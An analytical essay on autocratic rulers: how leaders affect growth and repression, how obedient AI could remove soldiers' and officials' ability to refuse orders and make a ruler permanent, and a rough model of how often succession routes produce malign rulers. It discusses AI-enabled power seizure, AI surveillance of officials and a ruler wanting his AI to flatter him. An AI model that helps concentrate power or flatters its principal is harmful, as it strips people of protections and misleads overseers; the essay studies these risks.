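William Easterly and Steven Pennings doubt that anyone can tell which leaders deserve credit for growth. In 2020 they adapted a method economists use to judge teachers by their pupils' test results, and found that growth under a leader is a poor guide to what he contributed. Few leaders had an effect clearly different from zero.

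A simple example shows why. Suppose luck moves a country's growth up or down by about 5 percentage points in a typical year, while leaders typically differ in their true effect by 1 point. (Both figures are standard deviations.) Over ten years much of the luck cancels out, but the average still has a random error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the differences between leaders. The best estimate of a leader's effect is then

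1² / (1² + 5²/10) ≈ 0.29

times the extra growth under him. If the economy grew 3 points faster than expected during his ten years, he deserves credit for only about 0.9 of them, and even that is a guess.

Jones and Olken could still be right that leaders matter, because a study of 57 leaders' deaths can show that leaders differ without identifying which of them were good. But Easterly and Pennings' finding is a reason not to argue from famous cases, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, that autocracy works when the right man is in charge.

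Other researchers have looked for such benevolent autocrats more systematically and found that autocrats who seemed to raise growth were about as common as chance would predict. Most of these few had continued a boom that was already under way. Autocrats who lowered growth were more common than chance would predict. A ruler can wreck an economy with a war or a few seizures of property, but raising growth also takes investors, skilled workers and years of peace.

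Researchers have studied how a ruler's death in office affects economic growth much more thoroughly than how it affects torture or killing, although the effects on torture and killing would reveal more about the ruler's character.

### Worse people or weaker limits?

At least four things could explain why personalist rulers have a worse record on average. They may be worse people, face weaker limits, have more to fear from losing office, or know less about what is going on because their subordinates are afraid to tell them.

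Data on regime types cannot show whether parties select better leaders or restrain bad ones. Suppose 10 per cent of party leaders commit atrocities and 40 per cent of personalist rulers do. Parties might select better people, so that only 10 per cent of their leaders are malign, or 40 per cent of both groups might be malign and parties might stop three-quarters of theirs. The two explanations make different predictions only about party leaders who escape their party's control.

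| Explanation | Party leaders who commit atrocities | Personalist rulers who do | Party leaders who do after escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties select better people | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Parties restrain bad people | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Stalin and Mao escaped control and did far more harm than most personalist rulers, which seems to favour the second row. But a leader who wants unlimited power and will hurt people to get it is more likely to escape control, so those who do are probably worse than the average party leader. Stalin's and Mao's ideology and the size of their countries also added to the death toll.

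A better test would follow one leader before and after he consolidates power, as historians have done with Mao. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, shows that dictators' personal power changes enough over time to study this way. On average, it rises quickly during their first years in office and levels off after about twenty years. New dictators usually gain control of the army faster than of civilian institutions.

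One has to compare each leader's early years with his own late years, because half of the leaders in these data last no more than about five years, and those still in power after twenty are a small and unusual group. Even then, a leader who has learned of a plot may respond by both grabbing power and repressing people, so the power grab may not be what caused the repression.

To test whether personal power makes a ruler behave worse, it would help to find events outside his control that strengthen him. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda point to failed coups, after which a ruler's colleagues find it harder to threaten him for a while. Whether a coup fails is partly luck, but a ruler who has just survived one is also frightened and angry, and may be harsher for that reason. A rise in the price of oil gives him money to buy support without frightening him, and higher oil income does tend to make rulers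 more personalist. But that income also pays for more police, which could itself increase repression.

The death of a powerful predecessor may be the cleanest case, because it makes a leader stronger without obviously putting him in danger. The research on retired leaders found this gain in strength by looking at appointments and elections, not torture or killing. If more people were imprisoned after retired leaders died, weaker limits on the leader would be the most likely reason.

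Studying selection would instead require comparing different people under the same limits. *Cursus Honorum* (Baturo 2016) shows that regimes do put different people in charge. It covers the careers of 1,501 leaders who held office between 1960 and 2010, and finds that the leaders of party regimes resemble democratic leaders in careers and experience more than they resemble other dictators. These differences make it more plausible that leaders' characters also differ between regimes, though a long political career is not itself a moral quality.

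The closest study is about former rebels. Writing in 2015 for Arms Control Wonk, a blog about weapons policy, Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz reported that leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion against their government were five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who had not. They argue that former rebels care more about national independence and trust allies less. Whether rebellion changes people or attracts a certain kind of person doesn't matter here, because in both cases the leader who takes office is a different sort of person.

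The comparison is still imperfect. A former rebel may have a loyal army, which weakens the limits on him, and foreign enemies who opposed his revolution. A ruler may also sincerely believe that a nuclear weapon will protect his people, so wanting one is not necessarily malign.

Weeks and Jeff Colgan concluded in 2015 that the regimes most prone to start conflicts were those in which a revolution had produced a personalist dictator. The revolution had probably brought an unusually bold man to power, and then no one could restrain him. If so, selection and weak constraint make each other's effects worse, and neither has a fixed share of the blame.

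Poor information is easier to rule out as an explanation for bad behavior in particular cases. A ruler who makes mistakes because no one tells him the truth should change course when someone does. Mao had at least heard that the Great Leap Forward was failing after Peng's letter, but he punished Peng. False reports can hardly explain why a ruler has prisoners tortured for years, as Bashar al-Assad did.

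## What changes when the ruler controls aligned AI?

All the rulers described so far needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refused. In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines sent marines with armoured vehicles against a crowd protecting mutinous soldiers. The marines would not attack the crowd, and Marcos fled the country two days later. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed.

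One officer's refusal is often not enough to stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the army he commanded near Beijing against protesters in the capital. The leadership replaced him, and his former troops took part in an assault that killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. A ruler whose AI-controlled weapons followed his instructions would not need to find a replacement commander.

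### What would still hold him back?

Rulers also need people to work and pay taxes, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to keep them healthy. Oil has already weakened this need in some countries. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and secure public jobs, but in Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's family has grown rich on oil while much of the population remains poor. Fear explains some of the Gulf rulers' generosity. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new spending. A ruler with machines for soldiers would not need to spend money to placate protesters.

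Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a report in 2025 on how a small group could use AI to seize power without the wide support that coups have needed. An autocrat already in office could likewise use AI to rule without his supporters.

Some limits on the ruler would last for a while. Machines need chips, electricity and repairs, so engineers could still stall. Foreign governments might have AI of their own. The ruler would also have to trust that whoever trained the system had not secretly made it loyal to someone else. But he could become much more dangerous long before machines did every job, for instance once they could replace the few thousand troops who guard the capital.

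Party leaders now behave better than personalist rulers, and how much worse obedient AI would make them depends on why. If parties mainly restrain bad people, obedient AI would make party leaders about as dangerous as personalist rulers, but it would change much less if parties mainly select better people.

AI would also free rulers who want to be less repressive. An heir who wanted to end torture would no longer depend on the security chiefs he inherited from his father. If machines guarded him, he could order the prisons opened without the chiefs' support.

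### An adviser no one can bribe

With aligned AI, a ruler would no longer have to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones. The AI could judge a plot's chances as well as the most competent adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model, but no reward would persuade it to join one, so the ruler could safely use the most capable system available.

A ruler who controlled aligned AI would probably make fewer mistakes. In 1958, an AI with satellite images of China's fields could have told Mao roughly how much grain there was, whatever his officials reported. That would have helped only if Mao had wanted to know, and his treatment of Peng Dehuai suggests that he did not.

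A cruel ruler's incompetence has often protected everyone else. Personalist rulers who wanted nuclear weapons have tended to fail, partly because they had weakened their own ministries. A ruler with capable AIs as engineers would not have that problem.

Aligned AI would also help rulers who care about economic performance. In Zakharov's model, these dictators lose power sooner because the able people they hire are less loyal. If AI did the work instead, caring about performance would no longer shorten a ruler's time in office.

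A ruler could also use AI to watch the people he still employed. One reader of *China won't win the AI race*, an essay from June 2026, suggested that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity, perhaps better than human officials can. This would change who reaches the top. Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Juan Carlos all rose under superiors who did not foresee what they would do with power. A system that monitored every senior official's conversations might well have exposed Gorbachev's private doubts. It could also pick out officials who enjoy hurting people, if the ruler asked it to.

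### The last succession before AI

Insiders are the main threat to most autocrats. If AI guarded rulers and watched the insiders, most rulers might leave office only when they died. A ruler with a 10 per cent chance of being ousted each year can expect to last about ten years. If the chance were 1 per cent, he would probably die in office. Better medicine could postpone his death, and he could leave instructions for the AI to follow afterwards, so the succession that put him in power might be the last that anyone else could influence.

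AI is more likely to arrive during a long reign than a short one. Suppose half of a country's leaders last 5 years and half last 25. A randomly chosen date has an 83 per cent chance of falling under a long-serving leader, because such leaders account for 25 of every 30 years. Long-serving leaders are also the most likely to have overridden a term limit or taken power from their colleagues. A party that usually produced modest, replaceable leaders could still have one of the exceptions in charge when AI arrived. Xi Jinping, who is 73, has led China for 14 years, and Vladimir Putin, who is 74, has dominated Russia for nearly 27. Kim Jong Un has ruled North Korea for 15 years and is only in his early forties.

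If ambitious officials expected AI to make a ruler permanent, they would lose the reason to wait that term limits give them. Even a plot with little chance of success could be the best opportunity an official would ever have. The incumbent would know this and might purge possible plotters first. The last succession fight could then favour ruthless people more than earlier fights did. But many contenders may see AI only as a tool for economic growth.

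Once secure, the ruler could name an heir without fearing him, because he could instruct the AI to obey the heir only after his own death. He could also choose a weak candidate, since an heir protected by AI would need no followers and no skill at defeating rivals. He could simply choose the child he loved most. That child would probably be more like an ordinary person than the winner of a power struggle is, though he would have grown up watching a father whom no one could contradict.

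### Would one man or a committee control it?

A ruling party could have its AI take orders from the leadership as a group. The AI could then enforce the bargain between a dictator and his allies, which, as Svolik points out, no court can do. For example, it could carry out major orders only if five of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee approved. It could also show every order to all seven. As with term limits, the members would have to insist on this while they were still strong enough to get it.

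Shared control would make it much less likely that malign people had the final say. Suppose one leader in ten is malign. If seven leaders were chosen independently and decided by majority vote, the chance that at least four were malign would be about 0.3 per cent. Real committees offer less protection, because the same patron often picks all the members, and ordinary people can agree to do terrible things. For example, Mao's colleagues helped him run the executions of the early 1950s.

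The rules would also need to protect the members from each other. Under simple majority rule, four of the seven could order the AI to arrest the other three. Someone would also have to administer the AI, and an official who could quietly change the list of people it obeyed might end up with all the power. Stalin gained power through the post of general secretary, which also looked like an administrative job when he took it in 1922.

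In China, Xi sets the general direction of AI policy. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of a state media report, shows him calling for Chinese superiority in AI, and for new laws and ways to monitor its risks. The session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018. In January 2026 he told officials that China must not let the technology "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026).

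Below Xi, several leaders share responsibility for AI. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whom some observers see as a possible successor, heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* took this as a sign that Xi was delegating more. Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs the party commission on cyberspace, a post Xi used to hold himself. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that this commission's office writes most of China's binding rules on AI and runs the mandatory testing of models. The state planning agency coordinates AI policy across ministries, and the armed forces follow AI through their own channels.

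Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls this system "fragmented by design" and notes that Xi has balanced his colleagues' portfolios instead of giving one of them the whole subject. A ruler worried about able deputies would do the same. Only Xi has authority over all of these bodies. The military commission, which would presumably command any AI weapons, now consists of him and one general.

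The party as a whole has been tightening its hold on technology. IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, describes the science commission, founded in 2023, as a return to the centralized, party-led system of the Cold War. According to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is now one of the planners' top priorities. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) presents an article published in September by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, along with a commentary arguing that the party's greatest worry about AI is losing political control.

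None of this settles who would give orders to a very powerful AI. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding was still discussing AI governance with foreign executives in October 2026, but hosting such meetings doesn't mean he has control. Sheehan warns that outsiders find the party's internal politics very hard to understand, and calls parts of his account informed speculation. The leadership may not have considered the question yet. If it came up now, Xi could probably settle it in his own favour.

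### Does secure power make people kinder?

In August 2026 the AI safety writer Seth Herd and a writer who goes by cousin_it debated what one person would do with sole control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Herd argues that past rulers were cruel mainly because of competition, fear, greed and ignorance. They could be killed if they lost power, they needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers lied to them. In his view, a ruler with a superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems. Herd also believes that most people wish others more good than harm.

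His argument relies on rulers being able to help others with very little sacrifice. A ruler who cares a thousandth as much about a stranger's welfare as about his own will help the stranger only if the benefit is more than a thousand times his own loss. Few policies pass that test today, but almost any would if machines could feed and house everyone at no noticeable loss to him. A little goodwill could then give billions of people a good life. But a ruler who wanted others to suffer could also harm them with very little sacrifice, and one who did not care about them at all might never give the order to help.

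Herd expects most rulers to improve over decades or centuries, as they reflect in safety, hear criticism and get honest answers from the AI. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. For the people most likely to gain such control, he puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent. He would rather no one built such AI until people understood it better. He thinks control by a small group would be safer than control by one person, but he fears giving everyone such AI even more, because the most vicious users might strike first with newly invented weapons.

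In reply, cousin_it points to Leopold II of Belgium, who treated the Belgians well while his agents terrorized the people of the Congo and forced them to work. Belgium had a constitution and a parliament, whereas nothing in the Congo could stop him. His character cannot explain the difference, because he ruled both at the same time. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with AI would not need to force people to produce it. cousin_it notes that American settlers did not need the labour of Native Americans, and that this did not save them. Herd replies that the settlers wanted land.

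These cases suggest that the powerful mistreat people when they can gain by it and lose little. The cases do not show how the powerful would behave if they already had everything they wanted. But cousin_it doubts that a ruler would ever run out of other uses for his resources. The ruler might prefer to spend them on creating beings he liked better than us. Even a well-meaning ruler might force his religion or ideology on everyone. If several rulers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would tend to win.

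They also disagree about whether a ruler would want the truth. cousin_it argues that rulers have always liked flatterers and would want their AI to flatter them too. Herd replies that a ruler would have to ask the AI to flatter him and would remember having asked, unlike someone who deceives himself without noticing. But remembering may not help as much as Herd hopes, since Mao surely knew after the Peng affair that his colleagues were afraid to contradict him.

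Some commenters doubt that comfort leads to moral growth. One imagines giving the same power to a three-year-old, who would meet no difficulties unless he asked for them and would be unlikely to grow into a wise adult. People often examine their lives only when something has gone wrong, and a ruler with endless entertainment could put off that examination forever. Another commenter observes that many safe, healthy people still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with the same worry might want to control culture and opinion. Herd replies that the ruler could most easily win people's approval by giving them what they want.

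A few rulers became much more secure in power over time, and they behaved very differently. The future Roman emperor Augustus helped draw up lists of political opponents to be killed in 43 BC, but after defeating his last rival he ruled fairly mildly for more than forty years. Caligula inherited the same throne in AD 37 and began by recalling exiles, but he was soon executing senators. Most surviving accounts of him come from hostile writers. Mao did more harm once his colleagues could no longer restrain him.

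Herd can reply that none of these men was truly secure, and Caligula's own guards killed him. The finding that repression rises as a dictator gathers personal power has the same limitation. A personalist ruler faces fewer checks but also has more to fear if he falls, so we cannot tell from the data what he would do without that fear. Herd is right that his claim has never been tested historically, but that also leaves little support for a figure like 1 to 10 per cent. His main historical example, the treatment of Russian serfs, rests entirely on answers from AI models. Even if Herd is right about the long run, a ruler who became kind after a century could not undo the killings of his first year.

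### Would AI bring different people to power?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, argued in 2025 that people who seize power are more likely than others to have dark traits such as psychopathy and sadism. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument about anyone who became dictator of the world. He adds that a dictatorship would end the public arguments through which societies have improved their morals. Herd agrees that the powerful are worse than average but thinks the difference is modest, because people also gain power by seeming trustworthy.

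According to one reply to MacAskill, taking over with AI might select for different traits. It could require less political manoeuvring and desire to dominate people, and more technical understanding and awareness of the stakes. Whoever succeeded might therefore be no worse than average. The reply also argues that public debate might stop improving morals anyway, since AI could become so persuasive that the better argument no longer wins. It adds that a wise dictator might even use AI to create something better.

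This reply fits the head of an AI company better than it fits an autocrat already in office. Xi and Putin did not need to understand machine learning to reach the top. They only need to control the people who understand it, which takes political skills they already have. The reply would apply more to an engineer or official who took over the system from inside, as the administrator in the earlier example might. Even then, technical skill does not indicate kindness any more than other kinds of competence do.

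### A future led by the Chinese Communist Party

According to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, most people would probably live fairly well if the Chinese Communist Party came to control the far future through superintelligence. Leaders might tolerate protest and free speech if no one could overthrow them, and use small drones to stop only serious violence. AI could run a planned economy without blunders like the Great Leap Forward. However, by the essay's own account, authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched.

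The essay's main objection to such a future is that it would miss most of what could be achieved. It argues that moral ideas advance through open debate, and that a one-party society would have too little of it. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but has become far more liberal under democratic institutions, so the essay blames China's political system rather than its culture.

The weakest part of the essay is its treatment of minorities. It gives their persecution little weight in the long run because by then they may have assimilated, perhaps by force, or may be a tiny share of the population. But a ruler who erases a people has shown how he treats those who do not fit his plans, and the far future would contain many new groups who might not fit them either.

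Critics of the essay doubt that the West would do much better. One leans slightly towards a future led by the Chinese Communist Party, partly because many people in the West believe in eternal punishment and might one day create a hell. In reply, another commenter cited a survey in which 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, everlasting punishment for some people, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. The researchers had excluded almost two-thirds of participants, mostly for careless or inconsistent answers, so a gap this small may mean little. The public's views also matter less than those of whoever instructs the AI.

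*China won’t win the AI race* concludes that a Chinese victory would not be much worse than an American one. It predicts that AI will entrench an oligarchy in the United States, and argues that the Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power gives it a strong reason to keep AI under human control. But if the AI reliably obeyed the party, the same fear would be a reason to use it against opponents.

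In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant expects the Chinese Communist Party to share the wealth from AI more evenly than the American government would. Another replies that Xi's record is mixed, because he has campaigned against poverty and inequality but opposes generous welfare payments and tells young people that hardship builds character. The second participant prefers the United States mainly because courts and elections would give it more chances to change course before anything became permanent.

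These discussions mostly treat the party as a single actor with lasting values. If the general secretary alone controls the AI, his values will matter more than the party's, and his successor may have different ones.

### Which historical evidence still applies?

Comparisons of regimes would become much less useful, because they reflect both a ruler's character and limits on the ruler that AI would remove. Some evidence about individual rulers would still be useful.

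| Evidence from the past | Value for predicting a ruler with aligned AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How he rose to power | High | The same filters choose the last ruler before AI |
| Cruelty to people who could not threaten him | High | Fear explains little of it |
| Killing powerful rivals | Lower | He may have acted out of fear, which AI could remove |
| Good behaviour under strong colleagues | Low | They could have punished him |
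| Disasters caused by false reports | Low, unless he ignored the truth | AI could give him accurate information |
| Economic growth | Very low | It depended on officials, workers and luck |

Xi's treatment of the Uyghurs is among the more useful evidence about him. Attacks and riots linked to Xinjiang had killed several hundred people in the years before the mass detentions, so the authorities had a real security problem. But most of the people they detained had done nothing violent and could not have threatened Xi's hold on power. This suggests that he gives such people's welfare little weight compared with order and unity, though it does not show that he wants them to suffer. If AI could prevent attacks without camps, a ruler who cared only about security would no longer need them, but one who wanted to remake the Uyghurs as a people could use the AI to finish doing so.

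## How could one estimate the odds of a malign ruler for each route?

To compare routes, one needs the chance that each will bring a malign person to the top, before anyone knows who that person will be. Xi's record doesn't provide this, because it is evidence about one man who already has power. No one has measured the chance for each route, but one can estimate it roughly by starting with how common malign people are and adjusting for every filter they pass through.

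Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, explain why the general population is the natural starting point for an estimate. A ruler who inherits power or wins it by lottery is as likely to be malign as anyone else. Fierce competition may raise the chance, and careful selection may lower it. They define malevolent people as those with strongly elevated "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Not everyone in this group would be a malign ruler, since a narcissist may still wish other people well.

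### How common are malign people?

Psychopathy combines callousness and manipulation with, in most definitions, impulsive and antisocial behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples covering 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5 per cent were psychopaths. Studies that used the standard clinical checklist, which gives weight to criminal behaviour, found a rate of 1.2 per cent, while those that used other measures, mostly questionnaires, found 5.4 per cent. The rate was 7.9 per cent among men and 2.9 per cent among women, which matters because nearly all autocrats are men.

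Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, applied six definitions of psychopathy to 682 people. They put clinical psychopathy at about 0.55 per cent, which is only about four people in the sample, and a milder form at 1.65 per cent. This time men and women did not differ significantly.

A diagnosis of psychopathy also covers many impulsive people, who are more likely to end up in prison than in power. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are callous ones with good self-control, who have no reason to see a therapist and are rarely convicted of anything. A later post, *What is malevolence?*, looks at wider survey evidence. Of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Many were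 probably thinking of someone who had wronged them. About 3 per cent of people who took an online test of dark traits averaged at least 4 out of 5.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that 1 per cent of people give others' welfare no weight or negative weight, but 0.5 or 4 per cent would also be reasonable. Most of the research on psychopathy also comes from Western democracies. *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people in less democratic countries describe themselves as having more dark traits. The base rate may be higher in the countries that produce autocrats, though living under a bad government may itself make people more callous.

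### Do dark traits help people rise?

People with dark traits tend to want power more than others do, according to research cited in *What is malevolence?*. It is less clear whether they are better at getting it. Impulsive psychopaths are more likely to end up in prison or homeless, but boldness, superficial charm and a lack of scruples can help a career. One study of 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work.

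The 2021 review of psychopathy found a rate of 12.9 per cent in samples from organisations, compared with 1.9 per cent in community samples. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the odds of psychopathy were almost eight times as high in the organisational samples. But the 12.9 per cent figure is based on three studies with 668 people in all. One covered purchasing and supply staff, and in another, of an advertising agency, about half the participants had junior jobs. The gap is therefore weak evidence about promotion.

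*A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of dark traits in politicians, with mixed results. In one analysis of elections around the world, a psychopathy rating one point higher was associated with a 6 per cent larger share of the vote. Among American presidents, boldness was associated with better leadership ratings, while impulsive and antisocial traits had almost no advantages. Most of this research is about winning over voters, which an official in a ruling party may never have to do. A more relevant study, of 231 local politicians in Britain, found that the more Machiavellian ones reported more political manoeuvring but did not get significantly worse performance ratings.

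Colleagues can only screen out malign people if they can recognise them. In a study of 91 leaders in German and Hungarian organisations, subordinates' ratings of the leaders' psychopathy correlated at only 0.26 with the leaders' own answers. Some of the disagreement may come from leaders who lied about themselves.

Even such weak impressions could make a difference if promotion depended on them. Suppose that, at a single promotion, a committee rejects the half of the candidates who seem most callous, and its impressions have a correlation of 0.26 with how callous they really are. If both follow a bell curve, someone in the most callous 1 per cent will get through about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for everyone else. Real committees also care about obedience, results and connections, so they are probably much less effective at screening out callous people, and may even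 favour them.

### Can experts rate rulers from a distance?

Another approach is to study the rulers themselves. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) uses scholars' ratings of 157 politicians who ran in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. Nai and Toros labelled 14 of these politicians autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump. On a scale from 0 to 4, the 14 averaged 3.05 for psychopathy, compared with 2.15 for the others. They also scored higher for narcissism and Machiavellianism. The gaps were smaller, but remained, when Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with other right-wing politicians.

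The gap in psychopathy was 0.67 standard deviations on the study's measure. If a group's average is that far above the population's, about 5 per cent of the group will exceed a level that only 1 per cent of the population exceeds. This would make autocrats about five times as likely as other people to be extreme cases, and the ratio would be higher if politicians in general are more callous than average.

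These ratings are limited evidence. On average, about six scholars rated each politician, using two questions per trait. All 14 "autocrats" had come to power through elections, several of them in democracies, and the study included no one from China or North Korea. The scholars also knew what the politicians had done. If they rated Putin as callous because of how he treats his opponents, that rating can't help explain why he treats them that way. Althaus and Baumann raise a similar worry about their own historical examples, because people look for dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good.

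Four-fifths of the studies that Smith and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on ratings from a distance. Raters' politics can badly distort these scores. In one study, strong Democrats gave Trump an average of 6.5 for Machiavellianism and strong Republicans gave him 3.8. In other research, raters gave Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il similarly high scores for sadism. This could be because the three men were alike or because the raters had the same idea of what a tyrant is like.

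Observers can also judge leaders too generously. Harry Truman said he had the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements, though Althaus and Baumann note that statesmen sometimes say such things to keep an alliance together.

### Multiplying the odds

Since direct ratings are so unreliable, it makes sense to work forwards from the population. Each filter gets a factor, which is a malign person's chance of getting through divided by an ordinary person's. A factor above 1 favours the malign, and a factor below 1 screens them out. The calculation is then

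odds at the top = odds in the population × factor 1 × factor 2 × …

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates. They represent the chance that a ruler is malign, whereas Herd's 1 to 10 per cent was the chance of a truly horrible outcome.

Suppose 1 per cent of people are malign, so the odds are 1 to 99. An heir who faces no filter has the same 1 per cent chance of being malign. A party official has to win five promotions, and each favours the malign by a factor of 1.3. Together they multiply the odds by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, which gives 3.7 to 99, or 3.6 per cent. If the officials who have risen this far then fight a violent struggle that favours the malign by a factor of 10, the odds become 37 to 99, or 27 per cent. If one party succession in three turns into such a struggle, the average is

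2/3 × 3.6% + 1/3 × 27% ≈ 11.5%

Now suppose that colleagues screen out dangerous people, so each promotion has a factor of 0.9. A smooth party succession then produces a malign ruler 0.6 per cent of the time, a lower rate than for an heir. But one party succession in three involves a struggle, which raises the party's average to 2.3 per cent.

| Route | Chance of a malign ruler if promotions favour the malign (1.3) | If promotions screen them out (0.9) |
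|---|---|---|
| Heir who faces no filter | 1% | 1% |
| Party, smooth succession | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Party, violent struggle | 27% | 5.6% |
| Party, one struggle in three | 11.5% | 2.3% |

A factor of 10 is high for a single fight. When two evenly matched men fight, each wins half the time, so even a malign man who never lost would be only twice as likely to win as an ordinary one. The factor for one fight cannot be much larger than the number of contenders. If six officials fight and each has a 3.6 per cent chance of being malign, the chance that at least one of them is malign is 20 per cent, so the chance that the winner is malign cannot be higher. Using 20 per cent instead of 27 would lower the party's average from 11.5 to about 9 per cent. A factor of 10 would require more contenders or several rounds, like Stalin's successive fights against Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev, and Bukharin.

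Multiplying the factors also assumes that each filter works as well as the one before. But a malign candidate who has fooled one committee is probably good at fooling others, so the fifth promotion is likely to screen out fewer such people than the first. Using 0.9 for all five factors may therefore be too optimistic.

A ruler who picks his own successor adds one more filter, with a factor that depends on the ruler. If the official with a 3.6 per cent chance of being malign were picked by a cruel ruler who favoured malign deputies by a factor of 3, that chance would rise to 10 per cent. A kind ruler with a factor of one-third would instead lower it to 1.2 per cent.

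### Heirs are not random people

The heir in the example is better than most real heirs because he has an average family and no rivals. In the earlier heredity example, the son of a very callous father was roughly two to four times as likely as a random person to be very callous. The table below uses a factor of 3.

| Heir | Factors | Chance that he is malign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parents, no rivals | None | 1% |
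| Malign father, no rivals | 3 | 2.9% |
| Malign father, and he beats two rivals | 3 × 3 | 8.3% |
| Malign father, and he wins a violent struggle | 3 × 10 | 23% |

Having a malign father raises the odds that a ruler is malign less than having to fight for power does. Even if 27 per cent of dynastic founders were malign, only about 1.5 per cent of their sons would be, provided the sons faced no other filter. Kim Jong Il, who had to outdo an uncle and a half-brother, is closer to the third row. The factor of 3 for beating two rivals is about the most that a contest among three people allows. An Ottoman prince with many brothers could be closer to the last row.

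Comparing peaceful inheritance with a party that sometimes breaks down is also unfair. If one hereditary succession in three became a violent struggle too, the average chance of a malign ruler would be 3.7 per cent for heirs with ordinary parents. That is worse than the 2.3 per cent for a party that screens out malign people, but much better than the 11.5 per cent for a party that favours them. When both routes lead to violence equally often, the ranking depends mainly on whether promotions favour malign people or screen them out.

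### Which numbers decide the ranking?

The base rate greatly affects every chance in the example but not their order. With the Spanish base rate of 0.55 per cent, the party that favours malign people has an average 7 per cent chance of producing a malign ruler. With the 4.5 per cent from the pooled studies, the average is 31 per cent. The unfiltered heir is less likely to be malign in both cases. The base rate would matter little only if the filters were extreme, a possibility that *What is malevolence?* raises for autocracies such as North Korea. If all the filters together multiplied the odds of a malign ruler by 1,000, the ruler would have an 83 per cent chance of being malign at a base rate of 0.5 per cent, and a 91 per cent chance at 1 per cent.

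Small changes in the other inputs can reverse the ranking. A party with promotion factors of 0.9 does better than an unfiltered heir only if fewer than about one succession in twelve becomes a violent struggle. If one in three does, the party matches the heir only if the struggle's factor is about 3 instead of 10, or each promotion's factor is about 0.76 instead of 0.9.

The length of reigns also matters, because AI will arrive under whoever is in power at the time. Suppose the winners of violent struggles rule for 20 years on average and other party leaders for 10. If one leader in three took power through such a struggle, the winners would be in power half the time. The chance that a malign ruler is in charge on a random date would then be 15 per cent instead of 11.5. If promotions screen out the malign, it would be 3.1 per cent instead of 2.3.

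Researchers could fairly easily measure how often successions turn violent by applying a fixed definition of a violent struggle to the historical record. The result would depend heavily on the definition. In the Soviet Union, a loose definition would count two of six successions, the ones after the deaths of Lenin and Stalin. But the losers of the first struggle were not executed until years later, so a strict definition might count only the second. Researchers could also record how many heirs had to defeat a relative, and how long each kind of ruler lasted.

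The factor for promotions is harder to measure, but it may still be possible. Researchers could ask junior officials or officers to rate one another anonymously, keep the answers secret from their superiors, and see twenty years later who had been promoted. An army or civil service in a democracy might agree to this, but a ruling party probably would not, and it may promote different kinds of people. Experiments in which officials choose between imaginary candidates would be quicker. They could show whether officials mind a reputation for cruelty, but not whether they would notice cruelty in a colleague who hid it.

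The factor for violent struggles may be impossible to estimate, because there are few cases and raters already know who won. Historians could reduce the second problem by collecting letters and testimony about all the contenders from before the struggle and removing the names, so that raters could judge the contenders without knowing what became of them. But Stalin's early life would be hard to disguise from anyone qualified to rate it, and after he won, his police had years to destroy or rewrite the evidence about the men he defeated.
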